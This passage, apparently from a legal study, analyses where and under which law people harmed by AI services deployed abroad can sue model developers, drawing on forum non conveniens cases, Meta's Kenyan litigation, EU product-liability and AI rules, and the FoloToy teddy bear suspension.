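Under *Owusu*, which EU courts still follow, a French or German judge cannot refuse to hear a claim against a local company just because the harm happened in Africa, but can sometimes pause it if a foreign court is already hearing the same dispute. Whether a subsidiary from outside the EU can be sued in the same case depends on each country's own rules, not on *Owusu*. Dutch judges agreed to hear the Nigerian farmers' claims against both Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary.

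American courts dismiss such claims much more readily. In *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), the estates of Scottish passengers killed in an air crash in Scotland sued the American makers of the aircraft and its propeller. They preferred American law because it imposed strict liability. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a dismissal in favour of the Scottish courts. It held that judges should defer less to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court than to an American's, and that less favourable law abroad should ordinarily carry little weight in deciding whether to dismiss.

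In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. The Indian government sued Union Carbide in New York and argued that India's own courts could not cope with the case. A federal judge decided in 1986 that they could, and dismissed the case on condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts and not use time limits there as a defense. The government, which had claimed more than $3 billion, settled in India in 1989 for $470 million.

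Union Carbide was sued in its own country, as Dyson later was. American judges also ask whether the foreign court is an adequate alternative, but they tend not to see delay, inexperienced lawyers or a lack of funding as enough to rule it out. If an English judge had applied Popplewell's approach to Bhopal, the victims' ability to pay for the case would have mattered much more.

### Where claimants can sue an AI developer

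The developer's home country therefore usually matters more than the location of the computers that run its model. A claimant can generally sue an American company in the state where it has its headquarters or legal registration, typically California and Delaware for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but risks a dismissal in favor of a foreign court, as in the Bhopal case. A claim against Mistral AI would start in France, where the judge could not decline it on that ground. Stability AI has its head office in London, so the Dyson rules would apply. Someone injured by a product built on a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba may have to sue in China, or win elsewhere and then find assets to collect from.

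Large developers also have subsidiaries in other countries. OpenAI, for example, has an Irish company that deals with customers in the EU. A claimant could sue that company in Ireland, but would have to base the claim on something it had done. If it only sells access to European businesses, it has probably played no part in supplying a clinic in Nairobi. The same problem would arise with a London subsidiary as an anchor defendant, because the claim against it might not raise a real issue to be tried. If the American company itself had a place of business in London, however, the claimant could serve it there, and the company would have to prove that another court was clearly more suitable.

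The contract between developer and deployer often names a court for disputes or requires arbitration, a private process in which the parties choose the decision-maker. These clauses rest on consent, so they generally do not bind an injured person who was not a party to the contract. In England, however, someone who enforces a benefit under another person's contract must normally accept its arbitration clause, and American courts sometimes reach a similar result when a claimant relies on the contract's terms. Neither exception covers a patient who alleges only that the developer was careless. The deployer's own terms may bind her if she accepted them to use the service, but the developer could not automatically rely on those terms.

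The clause still matters between the companies. A developer that lost in court and wanted the deployer to repay it might have to start a separate arbitration, and the arbitrator might disagree with the judge about who was at fault.

### Meta in Kenya

Claimants can also sue where they were hurt. Kenyan courts have done the most to test this against a foreign technology company, in three claims against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes how they began. Two concern people who reviewed harmful posts in Nairobi for Sama, a company that Meta had hired. Daniel Motaung, a South African reviewer, sued both companies in 2022 over his working conditions, and a larger group sued in 2023 after losing their jobs.

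Meta replied that it was not in Kenya and did not employ the reviewers. In February 2023 a judge of the employment court refused to remove it from Motaung's case, partly on the ground that Meta offered its products to the Kenyan public and earned advertising revenue there. Another judge regarded Meta as the reviewers' true employer, partly because they worked with its software. Meta appealed against rulings in both cases, and the Court of Appeal of Kenya dismissed its appeals in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). AP reported that the group, by then about 185 people, was seeking $1.6 billion.

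The claim over violence in Ethiopia is closer to a case about a deployer's users. In 2021 gunmen shot dead Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, outside his home, three weeks after Facebook posts began inciting people against him. His son and two other petitioners allege that Facebook's recommendation software spread hatred during the Tigray war and that the company failed to remove it. Meta asked the Nairobi court to reject the petition, in part because users' disputes go to American courts under Facebook's terms. In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), a judge of the High Court of Kenya refused because the petitioners were alleging violations of constitutional rights, not breach of contract, and because they alleged that reviewers in Kenya had made the decisions whose effects reached Ethiopia. He referred the case to a panel of at least three judges because it raised new questions,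 including how far companies should answer for harm caused by AI.

The employment ruling is the more useful precedent against a model developer, because a developer that sells hosted access to Kenyan businesses also does business in Kenya, even without an office there. The Ethiopian case relied on reviewers in Nairobi, and most developers have nobody comparable in a deployer's country. Neither ruling concerned negligence or decided that Meta had done wrong.

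The cases have also been slow. The petitioners could not find an address for Meta in Kenya, so they had to get permission to serve the Ethiopian claim in California. The parties then spent years on jurisdiction. Gathimba (2026) reported in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, almost four years after it began. Gathimba also argued that Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, had effectively sided with the company.

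### OpenAI in Ontario

An Ontario court has accepted a case brought directly against an AI developer. Canadian newspapers sued OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had collected the articles and trained its models elsewhere (Canadian Press, *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*, 2025). In November 2025, Justice Kimmel allowed the case to continue against six OpenAI companies (Wolanski and Taillieu, *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*).

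The claims were for copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, points out that the judge did not decide whether Canada's copyright statute covers training done abroad. A court can therefore have authority over a developer even if local law does not cover what the developer did. Jurisdiction would be simpler in a personal injury claim, because Canadian courts generally accept a case if someone committed the wrong within the province. An Ontario patient who took a wrong dose at home would have a good argument that the wrong happened there.

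### Collecting on a local judgment

A claimant who wins in Kenya against a developer that keeps its money elsewhere and refuses to pay must ask a court in the developer's own country to enforce the judgment. English courts can enforce money judgments from Kenya and Zambia under a 1920 statute covering parts of the Commonwealth, but not against a company that neither carried on business in the foreign country nor accepted the authority of its courts. Vedanta's offer to accept the authority of the Zambian courts was significant because it would have made a Zambian judgment against the company enforceable in England.

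Many American states, including California, enforce foreign money judgments on broadly similar conditions. Defending a case on its merits usually counts as accepting the foreign court's authority. Having an office in the country may also count if the claim arises from that office's work, but online sales are less certain to. These state laws cover only payments of money. The petitioners in the Ethiopian case want a compensation fund, but they also want Facebook to change how it recommends posts and to hire more reviewers. A Californian court would have no similar statutory duty to enforce an order for those changes.

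A dispute over oil pollution in Ecuador shows the risks for both sides. Texaco persuaded American judges to dismiss the case so that it could be heard in Ecuador, where the courts later ordered Chevron, Texaco's new owner, to pay $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost nothing in Ecuador to seize. In 2014 a New York judge found that the claimants' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud and bribery, and blocked them from enforcing it in the United States. The fraud finding makes the case unusual, but Chevron would have had to pay much sooner if it had owned substantial assets in Ecuador. A developer with many paying customers in Kenya is more exposed than Chevron was, because a Kenyan court might be able to order those customers to pay the claimant what they owe the developer.

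### Whose law applies

Once an English or EU court has accepted a case, it looks first to the Rome II Regulation, which Britain kept after Brexit, to decide which country's law applies. This is usually the law of the country where the damage happened, even if the careless decision was made elsewhere. Exceptions include cases where both parties live in the same country or where the case is clearly much more closely connected with another country. Victims of environmental damage may choose the law of the place where the polluter acted, but that option would not help a person injured by an AI service.

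The governing law determines whether a duty exists, how long the claimant has to sue and how the judge assesses compensation. Moving the case to London therefore does not bring English time limits or levels of damages. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. A survivor and three bereaved relatives sued the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, in Dortmund. The court accepted jurisdiction, but in January 2019 it dismissed *Jabir v KiK* because the claim was too late under Pakistani law, without deciding whether a buyer owed the workers anything.

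Hamida Begum's claim over the shipbreaking death also risked being out of time, because Bangladeshi law allowed only one year to sue. English law can disregard a foreign time limit that would cause undue hardship, and the High Court was left to decide whether that exception applied in her case. Relying on the exception is risky, so a claimant's lawyers need to check the foreign time limit before starting a long dispute over where to sue.

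The BHP case shows that local law can also help claimants. Brazil's environmental statute made BHP strictly liable as a polluter, and the English law on parent companies has no obvious equivalent. BHP also lost its argument that the claims were brought too late. A High Court judge had struck out the litigation in 2020, partly on forum non conveniens grounds, but the Court of Appeal restored it in 2022, as recounted in that court's judgment in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*.

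On 6 May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal against the liability judgment. English law normally allows no appeal against such a refusal. 2TG's *Court of Appeal Refuses Permission to Appeal Mariana Dam Case* (2026) explains that a trial judge's conclusions about foreign law count as findings of fact and are very hard to overturn, especially after a long and technical trial. The trial on causation and the amount of compensation will use a selection of claimants and start in April 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK* (2026).

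The environmental statute makes polluters liable, so it would not help a chatbot's users. The Brazilian Civil Code also imposes liability without fault on those whose activities by their nature create risks for others. The dam claimants relied on this rule as an alternative, but O'Farrell did not need to decide the point because she had found BHP liable as a polluter. Someone injured in Brazil by an AI medical service might argue that the rule covers the developer. That argument is untested, but the developer would face it in an English court as well as a Brazilian one.

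An AI service can also injure people in several countries. The Zambian villagers all lived around one mine, so one country's law covered them all. Claims against a text-message service with patients in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania could involve three sets of expert witnesses and three time limits. That makes a group claim more expensive, and a developer might have a duty to patients in one country but not in another.

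### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give claimants in Europe a different kind of claim for products first sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI and software used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a developer may be liable for a faulty model inside a deployer's service. A judge can presume a defect if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. If the maker is outside the EU, its importer or its representative there can be liable too.

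The rules exclude free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a business, which may protect a hobbyist but probably not a company that publishes model weights to attract customers. They also do not treat information itself as a product. A developer might argue that a wrong medical answer is only information, but the claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

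The directive will rarely help someone hurt outside Europe, because under Rome II the law of the victim's home country usually governs a product claim if the product was on sale there. A French developer could therefore face strict liability for harm its model causes in Lyon and a negligence claim under Kenyan law for harm the same fault causes in Nairobi, even if a French court hears both cases.

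### Where the clinic patient could sue

The English developer in the clinic example can be served at its office, so it would have to show that Kenya was clearly the better place for the case. The patient, her medical records and the company that ran the service are all in Kenya. But under Popplewell's reasoning, the judge should ask what the parties would dispute at trial. If nobody disputes that the dose was wrong, most of the argument would be about what the developer's staff did in England with two complaints.

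Her ability to pay for a case in Kenya could then decide the matter. Kenyan law, like Zambian law, does not uphold agreements to pay an advocate only if the case is won. The developer would point to the Meta cases, in which a Nairobi law firm has brought complex claims against a far richer company. She could answer that the firm had help from Foxglove, a British nonprofit, and that no charity has offered to help her. Still, a Kenyan firm might well manage her case, since one patient with one text message has a much simpler claim than 1,826 villagers. A judge could reasonably send her claim to Kenya but keep a claim by several hundred patients in the English courts. Her claim would also be hard to fund in England, because few English solicitors would take on a developer for a single award at Kenyan levels.

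If the case went ahead in England, she could ask to add the Kenyan company as a necessary or proper party. Kenyan law would govern in either country and would normally give her three years to sue. English decisions such as *Vedanta* would be persuasive under Kenyan law but would not bind a Kenyan judge. If she sued in Nairobi instead, the developer might ignore the case. To enforce a Kenyan judgment in England, she would then need to show that selling access to Kenyan businesses amounted to carrying on business in Kenya. The developer could remove that difficulty by promising to accept the Kenyan court's authority, and an English judge should be reluctant to send her to Kenya without that promise.

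In the American variant she would probably have to give up on England. The developer is not English, the injury happened in Kenya, and a London subsidiary that had nothing to do with the service would be a poor anchor defendant. She could sue in the developer's home state, but *Piper* and the Bhopal case give the developer a strong argument for dismissal. She would have a better reply than the Bhopal victims did, because the Indian company ran that plant from day to day, while here the American developer's model produced the dangerous message and its staff in the United States ignored the complaints. If the judge dismissed the case anyway, she should ask for the conditions that Union Carbide had to accept, so that the developer promised to appear in Nairobi and not to rely on time limits. The developer could then hardly object that the Kenyan court had no authority over it.

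In the subsidiary variant, she could easily sue the Kenyan company in Kenya, where it is based, and her claim against the English parent would follow the Vedanta pattern. Unlike Vedanta, the parent could now ask for the whole case to go to Kenya. With open weights, her choice of courts would depend on where the developer is. An English developer would still have to answer her claim in England, where it decided to publish the model. If the weights came from a Chinese company with no business in Kenya, she might win in Nairobi but be unable to collect, since Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. The Kenyan company might then be the only defendant worth suing.

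## What oversight of deployers courts might expect

A developer that owes a duty of care is liable only if it breached that duty. No court has decided what reasonable care requires of a developer in dealing with its deployers. Decided cases, legislation and industry practice give some idea of how much checking a judge would expect if the developer were found to owe a duty to the people who use a deployer's service.

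### How judges measure reasonable care

English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the cost and difficulty of preventing it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. The House of Lords held that the club had not been careless, because players had hit balls that far only about six times in thirty years. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a garage worker who was already blind in one eye. An accident was unlikely, but it could leave him totally blind, and goggles were cheap. By the same reasoning, a developer would need to check a service that advises on medicines much more closely than one that recommends shoes.

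The Stepney case also shows that a company can follow common practice and still be negligent, since employers did not usually give goggles to garage workers. Judges often accept common practice and published guidance as evidence of what is reasonable, but are not bound by them. The UK Supreme Court considered this in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), about knitting workers who had lost some of their hearing. Most of the employers had reasonably relied on an official 1972 code that tolerated noise of up to 90 decibels, and were liable only for exposure from 1990. Two larger companies knew more than the rest about the risk at lower levels, and were liable from about 1985. A leading AI developer is more like those two companies. If its own tests reveal a danger that industry guidance does not yet mention, it may have to act before the guidance changes.

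A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects judges in AI cases to consider industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested its model. Most of the taskforce's examples concern professionals who use AI. It thinks they are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate a new or untested system or to provide human oversight of its outputs. In the clinic example, those duties fall mainly on the Kenyan company and the clinics. A developer may normally assume that its deployers do this work, so its response after learning that one of them does not is the most important factor.

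### Payment terms, audits and leak detection

A claimant has to identify what the defendant should have done differently. In *Begum*, the shipbreaking case, Lord Justice Coulson suggested that Maran could have tried to tie the payments under the sale contract to the ship's delivery to an approved, safer yard (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2021). He thought such a payment term might have made the contract's neglected safety clause "more than words on a piece of paper". Although the remark was not necessary to the decision, Norton Rose Fulbright expects courts to be unwilling to let a company rely on a safety clause that it knew nobody would follow or enforce.

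A developer's usage policy can have the same weakness. If the policy requires a clinician to check every dose, the developer could block an account from answering dosing questions until the deployer names its clinicians and supplies some messages they have approved. It could withdraw permission if the deployer stopped supplying this evidence. This would be easier than Maran's task, because a developer that hosts its model still has influence over the deployer after the sale.

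The documents that Mr Justice Pepperall ordered Dyson to disclose early show what evidence a judge would want of how a company responded to a warning. Their dates matter as much as their contents. The chief legal officer's letters to the factory operator date from May to October 2021, one of the audit reports is from September, and the requests for work on rest days are from October and November. The judge thought the documents were likely to reveal what Dyson knew and whether it required the extra work despite that knowledge, which Dyson denied having.

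A developer's equivalent files would be its complaint records, safety reviews, messages to the deployer and sales correspondence. Its defence would be weak if its safety staff had questioned a medicines service in the same month that its sales staff raised the service's usage limit. An audit helps the defence only if somebody acted on its findings. Loblaw owed no duty to the workers at Rana Plaza, but if it had, 30 reported breaches without any follow-up would have been hard to defend.

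The Dutch judgment against Shell's parent is the most specific of the three because it identifies a particular safeguard, a leak detection system, which tells the operator that oil is escaping so that the pipeline can be closed sooner. The Hague Court of Appeal (2021) found that such a system would have led to an earlier shutdown after the 2005 leak at Oruma. Houthoff's *News Update Class Actions* explains why the parent was also responsible for installing one. From at least 2010, the parent had taken part in internal discussions about whether the Nigerian pipelines should have such systems, but it had not used its authority to make the subsidiary install them. It knew, or should have known, how badly another leak would affect people nearby.

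The court gave both companies a year to install the system, with a penalty of €100,000 a day if they failed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court finds Shell Nigeria liable for oil spills*. Its reasoning is narrower than that in the English cases in one respect. Roorda and Leader point out in *Okpabi v Shell and Four Nigerian Farmers v Shell* that the Dutch judges held that a parent could owe a duty only where the subsidiary was itself at fault, which English law does not require. Leader represented the claimants in *Okpabi*, but the difference is clear from the judgments.

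For a developer, the closest equivalent is a system that flags dangerous answers in a high-risk service and alerts someone who can stop them. Nobody could reasonably expect a model never to give a wrong dose, but a judge could more easily expect a developer that has discussed a known error with a deployer to check whether the deployer fixed it.

### Laws and guidance that could inform the standard

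No statute requires developers to supervise all their deployers, but several instruments cover parts of the problem, and they can matter even when another country's law governs the case. Article 17 of the Rome II Regulation requires judges to take account, where appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the defendant acted. A judge applying Kenyan law to a French developer could therefore consider the EU's AI rules as part of the facts. Those rules are not in force in England, so in a case against an English developer they would mostly be evidence of what the industry considers sensible.

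The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market when the duties began. They must give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Openly released models are largely exempt from this requirement, unless they are among the most powerful. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

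The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Wrong medical doses are not among them, so a developer could follow the chapter's main monitoring commitments without looking at a medicines service. The chapter's rules on incidents are more useful to a patient. Under them, a developer should send the authorities an initial report within 10 days if a model was involved in a death, and within 15 days if it was involved in serious harm to someone's health. These periods start when the developer learns that the model was involved in an injury, not when someone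 complains that an injury might happen. Still, they suggest that developers can investigate medical harm in days rather than months.

The due-diligence rules come from the same field as the parent-company cases. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which extends its established due-diligence approach to AI. Under the guidance, a company should look for harm connected with its business, try to prevent it, check whether the measures worked, report on them publicly and help to put right any damage it caused. The guidance is voluntary and covers business customers as well as suppliers. A company's responsibilities depend on its connection to the harm, but even one that did not contribute to a customer's wrongdoing should use whatever influence it has. A developer that provides hosted access has some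 influence because it can restrict a customer's account.

France's 2017 duty-of-vigilance law is stronger but narrower. It requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm, and it allows victims to claim compensation for damage that the plan would have prevented. In June 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the plan of the postal company La Poste was inadequate. The law covers subsidiaries and certain suppliers and subcontractors, but not customers, and Mistral AI is far below the size threshold.

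The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, would have applied similar duties to many more companies, but the EU cut it back in February 2026 before it took effect. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies whose EU turnover exceeds that amount. Member states must write it into national law by July 2028, and companies must comply from July 2029. The EU also dropped the requirement that every member state let victims sue for a careless breach, so whether they can sue now depends on national law.

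The directive covers only downstream partners that distribute, transport or store a company's product on its behalf. A hospital or clinic service that uses a model is a customer, not a distributor. Developers will argue that legislators deliberately excluded customers. That is a good argument against a general duty to police every deployer, but a weaker one when a developer has been warned about a particular dangerous service, because the directive does not replace ordinary negligence law.

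### What developers do in 2026

AI developers do little to check new customers. In 2026 the American consumer group PIRG tried to sign up with five companies as a developer of AI products. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use the models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time.

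A developer accused of failing to vet the Kenyan company could point to that test as evidence of normal practice. The patient could answer that one of the five did ask, so the question is feasible and costs almost nothing. The American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) would support her. Tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A customer can still lie on a form, but the question mainly helps the developer identify which accounts deserve closer attention.

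Developers are stricter about which countries they serve. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the places where they sell access, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies whose majority owners are in China and some other countries. These limits mostly concern national security and sanctions, and do little to protect a patient in a country on the list.

Once a customer has access, developers rely mainly on software to detect breaches. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by PIRG's education arm (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI said it monitors its services for violations and offers companies tools to detect harmful content. The researchers could not establish whether toy companies had to use those tools. OpenAI's standard terms for API customers have let it keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some approved customers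 can arrange for none to be kept. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic report banning are mostly involved in fraud, hacking or political manipulation.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

The suspension of FoloToy, an overseas deployer, is unusually well documented. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) describes the company as based in Singapore. FoloToy sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma, which ships from China and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Murray and colleagues bought Kumma and three other AI toys and tested how they answered questions about dangerous objects, sex and drugs.

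On GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in graphic detail and raised sexual subjects the researchers had not mentioned. It gave its most widely reported answer, step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, after they had switched it to a Mistral AI model. Combs (2025) and OPB both mention the match instructions without noting the switch. Which model gave the instructions would be essential in a lawsuit, because a child burned after following them would have had no claim against OpenAI over that answer. A deployer that lets users choose between models also makes it harder for any one developer to see what the product does.

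The toys' other results suggest that the deployer's own safeguards matter a good deal. Curio, another toymaker, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, yet its stuffed rocket refused most of the dangerous questions, though the researchers could not be sure which models it used. But OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is where Kumma did worst. If a court found that OpenAI owed the children a duty, it might expect the company to have warned toymakers clearly about this weakness, or to have tested long conversations on products it knew were for children.

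Within days of the report's publication on 13 November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. Those policies require businesses to keep minors safe, and OpenAI told the researchers that nobody under 13 may use its models. Murray and colleagues asked why it then let other companies put them in children's toys. A soft toy's purpose is obvious from its maker's website, so the rule risked becoming like the safe-yard clause in *Begum*.

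FoloToy stopped selling the bear, carried out what it called an internal safety audit, and resumed sales within a month. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (December 2025) reports that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual fetishes when PIRG retested it. The terms of OpenAI's suspension have not been made public. AFP found that FoloToy's website now listed the bear's software as a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

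These events partly support the argument that a suspended deployer will simply move to a rival. FoloToy did move, but sales stopped in the meantime and the bear that came back was safer. The suspension and the bad publicity happened together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. A single retest is also limited evidence, because Murray and colleagues had found that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times.

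American politicians directed their questions at the toymakers. Senator Blackburn's office published a letter that gave FoloToy until 25 February 2026 to explain, among other things, whether it kept transcripts of children's conversations. In March, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026), senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against companies that ignored OpenAI's warning about children under 13 and sold such toys as safe. The senators treated the developer's warning as a standard that the deployers had broken. Murray and colleagues thought the developer should also enforce it. If a court found a duty, it would probably have to consider both positions, and could hold both companies responsible.

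### How the type of access changes the standard

Reasonable care depends on both what a company knows and what it can do. The table applies the cases by analogy, and no court has endorsed its last column.

| Type of access | Power to intervene | Likely knowledge | Oversight plausibly expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own subsidiary | Can change the managers, budget, instructions and model, or close the service | Internal reports, and full records if it asks for them | Written safety procedures, regular reading of real conversations and proof that faults were corrected |
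| Hosted by the developer | Can restrict or suspend the account and change the model, but cannot run the business | Account details, complaints and any traffic it keeps | Questions about intended use, automatic checks on high-risk services and a prompt human review after a specific complaint |
| Resold through a cloud company | Can withdraw the model or ask the cloud company to act, depending on their contract | Often no customer names or messages, only complaints and public reports | An agreed way to pass on complaints, and follow-up if the cloud company does nothing |
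| Open weights | Can change later versions and enforce the licence in court, but cannot recall copies | Its own tests, published research and complaints | Careful testing before release, publication of known errors and warnings about new ones |

When a cloud company resells access to a developer's model, the cloud company may be the better defendant. It knows the customer, runs the computers and can close the account. The developer could reasonably leave routine checks to it, as Loblaw left factory visits to Bureau Veritas, but should make sure the contract assigns the work to someone. Otherwise each company could assume the other was reading the complaints.

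### Cost, privacy and small deployers

Reviewing every deployer closely would be unreasonable. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 20,000 deployers, and its staff read 50 conversations a month from each, spending two minutes on every one. They would need more than 33,000 hours a month, the work of over 200 people. If only 300 of the deployers give advice about medicines, reviewing just those would take 500 hours, which three or four people could do. Asking deployers about intended use therefore lets the developer concentrate its most time-consuming checks where a mistake could seriously injure someone. Software could reduce the hours further, although a judge would want to know how often it missed wrong doses.

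Privacy is a harder problem, because messages to a medicines service contain health information that patients may not want a foreign company to read. Consumer advocates face the same conflict. Murray and colleagues wanted stronger safeguards in toys but also criticised toys for recording children, and Senator Blackburn's letter treated stored transcripts as a danger in themselves. A developer can still do useful checks without reading everyone's messages. It could send test questions as an ordinary customer would, ask the deployer for its records of clinicians' approvals, or examine a few conversations with names removed. PIRG found Kumma's faults by buying one of the bears and talking to it, without seeing any children's data.

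A developer that has promised to keep no records could use the same methods. A court might accept the promise as reasonable for a bank or law firm but question it for an unproven medical service, where the records may be the only way to learn what patients were told. The promise would be much easier to defend if the deployer had agreed to keep its own records and produce them after a complaint.

Demanding too much could also exclude the businesses that most need an affordable model. A large hospital group can supply certificates, insurance and audits, while a text-message service for rural clinics may have four employees. If developers responded to liability by refusing all medical customers in poorer countries, some patients would lose advice better than what they had before. In English law, the Compensation Act 2006 allows a court to consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent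 a desirable activity or discourage people from undertaking it. This argument supports light checks at the start and stricter ones when something goes wrong, but it gives little support to a developer that let the service open without checks and then ignored complaints about it.

Restricting one function is often better than closing an account. A developer could turn off a service's dosing answers and leave its appointment reminders running. FoloToy's owners lost sales of a toy, but patients who rely on a text service might stop taking their medicine if it disappeared overnight. A careful developer would consider this risk when deciding how, and how quickly, to intervene.

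### Six weeks in the clinic example

In the clinic example, what the developer should have done in the six weeks before the patient's injury depends first on what the two complaints contained. A complaint that named the service and read "Your chatbot gave my mother twice the dose on the packet" would have required a quick response. A vague remark among thousands in a general feedback form might reasonably have waited, though a second one about the same company should have led the developer to connect the two.

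If both complaints were clear, somebody at the developer should have read them in the first few days, recognised a risk of serious injury and looked up the customer. The developer should also have saved the relevant messages. If it deleted its logs after 30 days, the conversations behind the complaints would have been lost before the patient was injured, along with evidence that might have helped either side.

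By the end of the first week, the developer could have sent the service some test questions about common medicines and asked the Kenyan company who was checking its doses. Neither step takes much effort. If the company had shown that a clinician approved every message and that the complaints concerned one mistake, now corrected, the developer would probably have done enough by watching the account for a while. If the company had not replied, or had admitted that nobody checked, the developer would have known that its own rule was being broken. A reasonable developer would then have turned off dosing answers, or suspended the service if it could not, probably within the second or third week. OpenAI acted against FoloToy within days of a report about a toy that had not been linked to any injury.

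If the developer owed her a duty, there would therefore be a strong case that doing nothing for six weeks breached it. Its best defence would be the volume of complaints. It might have received 10,000 that month, with the two about dosing arriving through a channel meant for billing. A judge might sympathise with a small developer that had never had such a complaint before, but a large one that sold its model to health businesses should have had a way of finding urgent complaints.

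The developer could also argue that even a reasonable response would not have saved her, because it would only have sent a warning, which the Kenyan company would have ignored. The House of Lords considered a similar defence in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), where a doctor who failed to attend a sick child said she would not have given him the treatment he needed anyway. The court asked whether withholding the treatment would itself have been negligent. A developer that had warned the company, received no answer and kept supplying doses would probably also have been careless, so it could not escape liability by claiming that it would have stopped at a warning. The argument would be stronger if the company had sent false approval records that a careful reviewer would have believed.

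In the subsidiary variant, the response should have been faster, since the developer could have told its own managers to put a clinician on the service that day. If a cloud company had resold the access, the developer should at least have passed the complaints on and asked what had happened. In the open-weights variant, six weeks was long enough to test whether the published model made the same mistake and, if it did, to warn the Kenyan company and other users, and reasonable care would probably have meant doing so.
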